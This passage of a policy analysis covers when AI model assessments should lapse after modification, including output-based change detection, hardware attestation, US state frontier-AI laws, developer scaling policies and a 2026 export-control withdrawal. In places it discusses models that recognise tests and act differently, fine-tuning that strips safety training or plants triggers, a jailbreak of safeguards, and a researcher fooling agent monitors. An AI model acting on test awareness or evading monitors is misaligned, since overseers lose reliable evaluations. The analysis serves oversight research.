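Other researchers have run tests of this kind, though they measured forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a very small network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. They compared several possible predictors:

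| Predictor | Share of the variation in forgetting it explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Change in outputs (KL divergence) | 0.96 |
| Change in internal activity | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |

Large movements in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. This is evidence against a rule based on how many weights changed or how far they moved.

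The best predictor, KL divergence, measures how much less likely the modified model is to produce the outputs that the original would have produced. If the original gives output *y* the probability *p*₀(*y*) and the modified model gives it *p*(*y*), then:

KL = Σ *p*₀(*y*) × ln(*p*₀(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task, so a developer wouldn't need to test every old ability to estimate how much the model had forgotten. The divergence explained less of the variation in forgetting in a language model with 3 billion parameters (R² of 0.71) than in their toy experiment.

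Later results are less encouraging. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that greater divergence accompanied more forgetting on one dataset, but often less forgetting on a set of biomedical questions. Each comparison used only six models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear relationship between divergence and forgetting under one training method and none under another. A regulator that relied on divergence would therefore have to check whether it tracks forgetting under each common training method.

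A theorem in *TMS* (2026) limits how much fine-tuning can change a model's scores, but the limit can be calculated only after training, so it doesn't supply the advance limit that Pacchiardi and colleagues found lacking. If a test scores answers from 0 to 1, the average score can't change by more than the average of √(2 × KL) over the test's prompts, where KL is the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' output distributions. A divergence of 0.02 on every prompt therefore allows the score to change by up to 20 percentage points. Ruling out a change of more than one point would require a divergence of at most 0.00005. The developer also has to measure the divergence on the test prompts, and at that point it could often run the test instead.

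### Tendencies as well as abilities

A model can do well on tests of ability while its behaviour gets worse, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that it would help to profile a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but they leave this to future work.

Three of the four have since helped to develop a way of measuring propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the fact that more ability is always better for a task, whereas a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. They express this as:

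P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

θ is the strength of the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, *a* sets how sharply success falls off outside that range, and *A* scales the highest value to 1. They used prompts to push models from six families towards or away from four propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer without knowing. Estimates from one benchmark predicted the models' behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone.

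In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues published test questions for 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They have checked the questions but not yet used them to measure any AI system. One AI model wrote each question to suit a certain range of propensity levels, and a second model tried to work out that range without seeing it. The second model got both ends of the range exactly right for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level for 83.2%. The list includes risk aversion and need for power but has no separate entry for sycophancy or for willingness to help with dangerous requests, so an assessor would still need other tests for these.

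The framework also doesn't set thresholds. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider them a policy choice and lacked data on how many modified models each threshold would catch. A regulator therefore has formulas for measuring distance but doesn't know how large the distance must be before a certificate should end.

### Noise, and models that recognise tests

Any threshold has to allow for chance, because a model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the baseline refuses 98% of harmful requests and a modified version refuses 97%, so that it gives harmful help 50% more often. With 500 requests for each version, an assessor using the usual 5% significance level would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,800 requests for each version. The conclusion can also depend on the choice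 of safety benchmark, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found, and more requests from the same benchmark would not solve that problem.

AI judges add their own bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A developer that uses its own model to mark a fine-tuned copy may therefore score the copy too highly.

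A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise tests, but that measurements of this ability are unreliable. A prompt that gets good results from one model may do no better than chance with another, and the ranking of the models can change depending on which ordinary conversations the tests are compared with.

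If an update makes a model better at spotting tests, an assessor could mistake the result for an improvement in safety. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises this possibility about OpenAI's training to reduce covert misbehaviour. The models took fewer covert actions after the training, but they also became more aware of their situation, which may account for some of the improvement.

Developers usually search a model's written reasoning for statements that it may be under test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that such counts can be too low, because a model may adjust its behaviour without mentioning the test. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing these statements barely changed the answers of openly released models. It is still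 unclear how much the problem distorts comparisons between two versions of a model. Assessors could reduce the problem by replaying real users' conversations to both versions.

### What a hash shows

If the assessor records a cryptographic hash of the weights file on the certificate, anyone with a copy of the model can check in a few minutes whether it is the certified version. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, which is usually 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

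A different hash doesn't show whether the change matters. Saving the weights in another file format produces a new hash, just as training on ten harmful examples would. A matching hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, filters or tools, which the assessor would have to hash as well.

Most customers never see the weights file and know the model only by its name. They can't tell from the name whether anyone has altered the model, just as a port officer can't tell from a certificate that is still in date whether anyone has altered the ship.

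### Testing a service through its answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) describe in *Model Equality Testing* how a customer could check whether a service has modified a model. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. Each answer was up to 50 tokens long.

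The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. It makes this count for pairs of answers from the trusted copy, for pairs from the service, and for mixed pairs. If the two sources differ, mixed pairs match less often:

difference = (average match within the copy) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between them)

The customer can judge whether the difference is too large to be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the difference each time.

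Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. At that setting, it detected a typical modification, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark in the text, 77.4% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning of only 42 steps more than half the time, even when the model was trained on computer code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a stricter false alarm rate of 1%. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

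Across pairs of services, the size of the difference was only a moderate guide to its importance, explaining about 39% of the variation in how far apart their programming accuracy was. An assessor could use such a test to decide when to look more closely, but would still need the safety tests to decide whether the certificate should lapse.

### Monitoring services continuously

A provider can change a model at any time, so a single audit soon goes out of date. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to detect changes in services that reveal the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the probabilities. These vary slightly between requests, partly because the servers process several customers' requests together, so the test compares averages over several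 requests.

To see how small a change they could detect, they made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each test on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA was harder to detect, probably because it changed the weights far less. Hourly checks with their method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the earlier test.

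Frequent checks need a very low false alarm rate. An hourly test with a 5% rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year for each service. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored 189 services for more than four months, therefore flagged a change only if the result was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in openly released models. The true number is unknown. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two others said they could not share details.

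The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the model's ordinary answers. The test searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that used only answers.

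A dishonest provider might recognise test queries and send them to the original model, while giving ordinary customers a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the queries in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to be hard to tell from normal use. A provider might also substitute another model for only some requests. The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) could detect this when it affected 10% of requests, using a few hundred queries that cost a few cents. It also allows for the many legitimate ways of running the same model, and it stayed within its false alarm limit on all 26 honest services tested.

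A service that passes may still have changed in ways the chosen prompts don't reveal. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof that a provider is serving the right model. For example, an auditor could miss a secret trigger phrase like the one Qi and colleagues built into a model.

An assessor with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a way to use this activity to check whether someone has removed a model's safety training. The check is based on how the activity separates harmful requests from others, and it classified 10 of 14 models correctly. It was tested on too few models, and made too many errors, to justify ending a certificate on this evidence alone.

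### Attestation by hardware

With the provider's cooperation, a customer could get direct evidence of which model is running. Some server processors and AI chips contain a secret signing key installed by the manufacturer. When the machine starts, the chip computes hashes of the software, and these can also cover the weights that the software loads. The chip signs the hashes, and the customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those on the certificate. If the hashed software includes the system prompt and filters, the signed hashes cover them too.

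The customer has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the chip's design. The provider must also link each answer to the attested machine, for example by having that machine sign its answers. Otherwise, the provider could attest one machine and serve customers from another. Because attestation relies on hashes, it reports harmless changes, such as a new file format, the same way it reports dangerous ones.

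A provider could attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced it, which would remove the need to trust the chip. In 2024 Gao and colleagues considered this far too slow, citing a system that took 41 minutes per prediction for a small image model. Chauvin and colleagues cite a newer method that still takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. They also mention a much faster check called TOPLOC, but it too needs the provider's cooperation. Without that cooperation, output tests are the main option for now.

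### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and alter it without the developer's permission. Thomson Reuters built Thomson-1.0-Large from Qwen3.5-397B in about three months, with a technical team of at most three dozen. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run at under $450,000, although the whole development programme cost about $40 million. Simpler modifications need far less. Qi and colleagues sabotaged GPT-3.5 Turbo with a few cents' worth of fine-tuning.

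Some checks are easier when a model's weights are openly released. Anyone can compare a file's hash with the published one, or run the original as the trusted copy in an output test. Outsiders have no such copy of a closed model, so the assessor would have to keep the certified version or a large sample of its answers.

But these checks work only on models offered to the public. If someone alters a copy and runs it on a private computer, nobody else can query it, and that person has no reason to attest to anything. The original developer may never hear of the change. A certificate could cover exact copies of the published file and lapse for any altered one, but this would protect only people who check which version they are using.

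Safety training is a weak basis for certifying an openly released model if a stranger can cheaply remove it. Before issuing the certificate, an assessor would need to fine-tune a copy as an attacker might and measure what that copy can do.

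## American state laws and developers' own policies on reassessing models

American lawmakers have largely left developers to judge when a model has changed too much for an old assessment to be reliable. California, New York and Illinois each require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. California's law doesn't define the phrase, and the other two states borrowed it. Developers therefore decide most cases under their own policies. Those policies once set fixed triggers, such as a fourfold increase in computing, but now rely mainly on the developer's view of whether a model has become significantly more capable.

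### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, covers foundation models (large general-purpose models) trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Under the law's definition, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below the threshold, but if its developer later uses 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

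The law counts each company's compute separately, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who uses, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. If a second company did the reinforcement learning in this example, neither company would be a frontier developer. A hospital that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with 10¹⁹ FLOP has no duties under the law, even if the model then behaves much worse.

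California requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the document that developers usually publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

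The law requires a developer to summarize any assessments it carried out under its own safety framework, but not to repeat its tests. If that framework allows a modified version to rely on an earlier model's results, the developer can presumably say so in its report and still comply.

Catastrophic risk also has a narrow meaning. According to Goodwin, it covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would very likely not have qualified, so an assessment of catastrophic risk could have left out its sycophancy.

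The law lets large developers define "substantially modified", but their frameworks must explain how they decide when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". This is like letting *El Faro*'s owner define a major conversion, but requiring the owner to publish the definition in advance and follow it. Because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, it has a reason to write a loose test, which is easier to satisfy.

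The company is responsible for the framework. A large developer must "review and, as appropriate, update its frontier AI framework at least once per year", and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The developer can complete this review without testing any models. In a ship's annual survey, by contrast, the surveyor goes aboard to look for alterations.

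A developer that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a transparency report, since deployment means making the model available to others. But the developer's framework must cover internal use (Mayer Brown, 2025). Every three months, large developers also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule.

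The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A missing or late report doesn't make it unlawful to keep offering the model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely tracking California's law in many respects. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same compute threshold and the same wording about substantially modified versions as California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue, so the heavier duties now depend more on the size of the company than on the size of its models.

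Under the act, companies that only use, host or build applications on another developer's model are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A developer may also have to report a serious safety incident involving a model that an unrelated party has altered. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows such a report to describe the limits of what the developer knows. Lawmakers thus recognised that the original developer may learn of a modification only after something goes wrong.

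New York may eventually clarify what counts as a substantial modification. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that this office can adopt rules to implement the act. Its rules could give examples of changes that do and don't require a report, as the FDA does for medical devices.

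Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, a requirement with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duty to have a framework also begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the act takes effect.

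| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Duty for each new or substantially modified model | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Main duties of a large developer as a company | Framework, reviewed yearly; summaries of risk from internal use | Framework | Framework, updated yearly; independent audit every year |
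| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois audit is the closest thing in American law to a ship's annual survey. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance, and the developer wrote much of what it must comply with, in its own framework. If that framework lets a version rely on old tests unless a benchmark score rises by ten points, the auditor can find that the company applied the rule correctly to every release, even if a version that became more dangerous without gaining ten points went untested. An auditor could add more by commenting on whether the rule makes sense.

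None of the three laws makes a model's legal status depend on its last assessment. Federal officials did force two released models off the market in June 2026, but they used export controls.

### Anthropic's fixed triggers and why it dropped them

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, published in September 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute rose fourfold, or after three months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much compute with algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

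A year later Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic had also just missed a deadline by finishing one round of evaluations three days late, a delay that it says on its policy page (2026) allowed better testing. Its rule had no equivalent of the six-month window allowed for a ship's annual survey, and the company responded to the missed deadline by changing the rule.

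The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from a dangerous level of ability or the required safeguards were in place. A new assessment could therefore also prevent a release until those safeguards were in place. Anthropic abandoned this structure when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its two main stated reasons were that a company that paused alone might let less careful competitors set the pace, and that nobody could yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had become dangerous.

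Anthropic's own experience gave the second reason some support. Earlier that month, the company had reported that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also notes that the new arrangement still depends largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself.

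### What prompts a new assessment at Anthropic now

The current version, in force since July 8, 2026, combines a regular schedule with two kinds of trigger:

| Event | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Three to six months pass | Publish a Risk Report on all its released models and some internal ones |
| It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | Publish a separate analysis of that model |
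| It finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models | Publish a separate analysis within 30 days |
| It changes a safeguard described in a Risk Report | Track noteworthy changes and generally explain them in the next report |

A minor release needs no separate analysis and can rely on an earlier one until the next Risk Report. That report covers every released model, though Anthropic expects to treat similar models together. Regular reports would therefore, in principle, catch a series of small updates even if none of them triggered a separate analysis.

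The second trigger compares a new model with the most capable model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, and a short analysis in a system card counts. If Anthropic publishes one with every minor release, the baseline rises each time, and capabilities could grow a great deal without any release being "significantly more capable" than the last. The policy gives no number for "significantly".

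The trigger for a separate analysis of a public release also depends only on the model's ability. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier made models more malicious but not more capable, so a model changed in that way could be released without a separate analysis. For internal models, the trigger is the level of risk, which can rise when a model becomes more likely to misbehave.

This policy puts more weight on internal use than the state laws do. Risk Reports must cover internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in a previous report, and at a minimum any model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model can influence how its successors are trained long before its public release, so a scheme that applies only from release may start too late.

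The weakest rule covers changes to safeguards. Anthropic promises to make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk, but it can usually wait for the next report before telling anyone. An outsider might therefore rely for up to six months on a description of filters no longer in use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and the company handles the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. Breaking a promise that appears only in the policy therefore wouldn't by itself breach SB 53.

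### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind at first also used multiples of effective compute to decide when to retest models. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tests after any increase of more than twofold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three companies chose twofold, fourfold and sixfold for much the same purpose, which suggests that none of them based its figure on a measured relationship between compute and danger.

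OpenAI's framework of April 2025 replaced the multiple with a list of situations. It covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers an existing model when a significant change in how people can use it, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means that earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. This condition is close to a test of whether the original reasons for approval still hold. However, the framework covers incremental updates and distilled models only if the increase in capability is unexpectedly large. It also covers significant AI agents used internally if they substantially advance the limits of what models can do.

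Ten days after publishing that version, OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The update hadn't made the model unexpectedly capable, so this trigger would not have applied.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy provides for a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. A later version of the same model needs another if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Otherwise the company can rely on the first assessment. The company also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that might greatly speed up AI research.

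All three policies therefore allow a minor version to rely on earlier work, and capability is the main criterion. The developer has to run at least some tests to know whether capability has jumped, so in practice "no new assessment" usually means a short check.

### Two minor releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4, when the fourfold and six-month triggers were still in force. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic stated that the new version met neither trigger, so its policy required no further testing. It ran automated tests anyway to check this assumption, and kept the same safeguards as for Opus 4.

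Anthropic later assessed the two versions together. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed that summer posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the report also argued that its conclusion would hold for future models within a stated scope. This arrangement resembles an FDA change control plan, but Anthropic was both the developer and the main assessor, and no authority had approved the scope.

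In February 2026, Anthropic instead ran a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities on Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a separate sabotage report. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. A customer judging by version numbers alone might have expected the step from 4.5 to 4.6 to be smaller than the step from 4 to 4.1. Developers choose these numbers partly for marketing, and a rule that exempted "point releases" would give them a reason to label larger updates that way.

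Outside evaluators sometimes test such releases too. METR ran its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

### Whether Anthropic's reports kept up with its models

Since rewriting its policy, Anthropic has published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, which meets its promise of one every three to six months. METR's reviews show how quickly each report went out of date.

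The February report's argument about automated research applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the report did not cover.

The August report described the models in use on July 15. Later events overtook it within four months:

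| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since July 15 |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| October 20 | METR reviews the section on misalignment | 97 |
| November 5 | METR reviews the section on automated research | 113 |
| November 9 | Date of the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | 117 |
| November 10 | Anthropic announces that it has met its threshold for automated research | 118 |

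In its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR broadly supported Anthropic's rating of the risk as low. It did so mainly because the models had limited abilities, and gave less credit to the safeguards and the training. An assessment made on that basis is likely to expire quickly, because each new model removes some of the limits. The review was also fairly light, as METR worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but removed nothing.

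Anthropic considers the threshold in the November review met if the company's progress in AI capabilities is twice as fast as before, or the company expects it to be, and if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. It would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a less certain estimate and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

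In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. So the August report was probably right on July 15, but by a margin of about 1.5% on that indicator. A result so close to the limit can't support another six months of reliance. A ship with 20 millimetres of spare freeboard stays safe between surveys because that margin doesn't shrink by itself, whereas Anthropic expected its figure to keep rising.

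Faster progress also makes any fixed interval less useful. Anthropic's policy illustrates a doubled pace with effective compute that grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. Over six months, that is a ninefold increase instead of a threefold one:

√9 = 3 and √81 = 9

Under the old fourfold trigger, a developer would have tested after about seven and a half months on the slower path and a little under four on the faster one. Unlike a fixed schedule, a trigger tied to progress automatically shortens the interval when progress speeds up. The drawback is that someone has to measure the progress in time. In October, Anthropic warned in its stock market listing documents that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. According to Zinner, it added a week later that this had already happened.

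*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the August report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic then revised its view of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap could arise without any change in the models' weights or capabilities, so no trigger based on capability would have exposed it. Testing safeguards directly is more likely to reveal such faults. Early in 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors its AI agents, and succeeded with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would still find this very hard, because monitoring of their written reasoning would probably expose them.

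METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than testing one model before its public release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR examined the agents that each company used internally over a four-week period. Such an assessment can cover unreleased models, safeguards and the company's pace of research together, but readers may still be unable to check the result. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive data and then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

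Anthropic's announcement of November 10 makes one part of its policy hard to apply. The company must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. In the announcement, the company says it has met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. But the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says the model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On a literal reading, the next report might not need an outside review, because the company has met the threshold but none of its models has.

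## The withdrawal and return of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Nobody had altered either model, whereas the *El Faro*, *Sewol* and GPT-4o cases all concerned how much a change to a product mattered. Officials acted on new information about a way around Fable's safeguards, and they lifted the controls after Anthropic modified the product.

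### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. The two share the same underlying model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's main account of the episode. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for potentially harmful hacking help. A certificate tied to the weights could not have distinguished the version Anthropic considered fit for the public from the one it restricted.

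The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable's safeguards before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

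Any such approval was informal. President Trump had signed the order on voluntary access to new models only a week earlier, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to devise the classified tests and the framework, so neither was due until August.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models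 stayed available.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public rulemaking. He relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. He also relied on the bureau's power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

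Lawyers doubted that either power covered people who merely use a model over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had not treated remote use of software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. The military intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner.

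Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that access might amount to a release of the technology, since a rival could train its own model on Fable's answers. The essay finds this weak because engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of work, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

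Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal case for the order was plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about hacking might qualify. But that would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

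### The decision and the evidence for it

Lutnick signed the letter, and no other department had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress had already asked whether the department had skipped a review and public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technology. Kessler answered only that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licences.

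Lutnick didn't explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such evaluations. CAISI does not appear to have published one. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome.

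Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do this too, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These results are good evidence that the reported tasks needed no special ability, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have made possible, which matters more to a government worried about foreign intelligence services.

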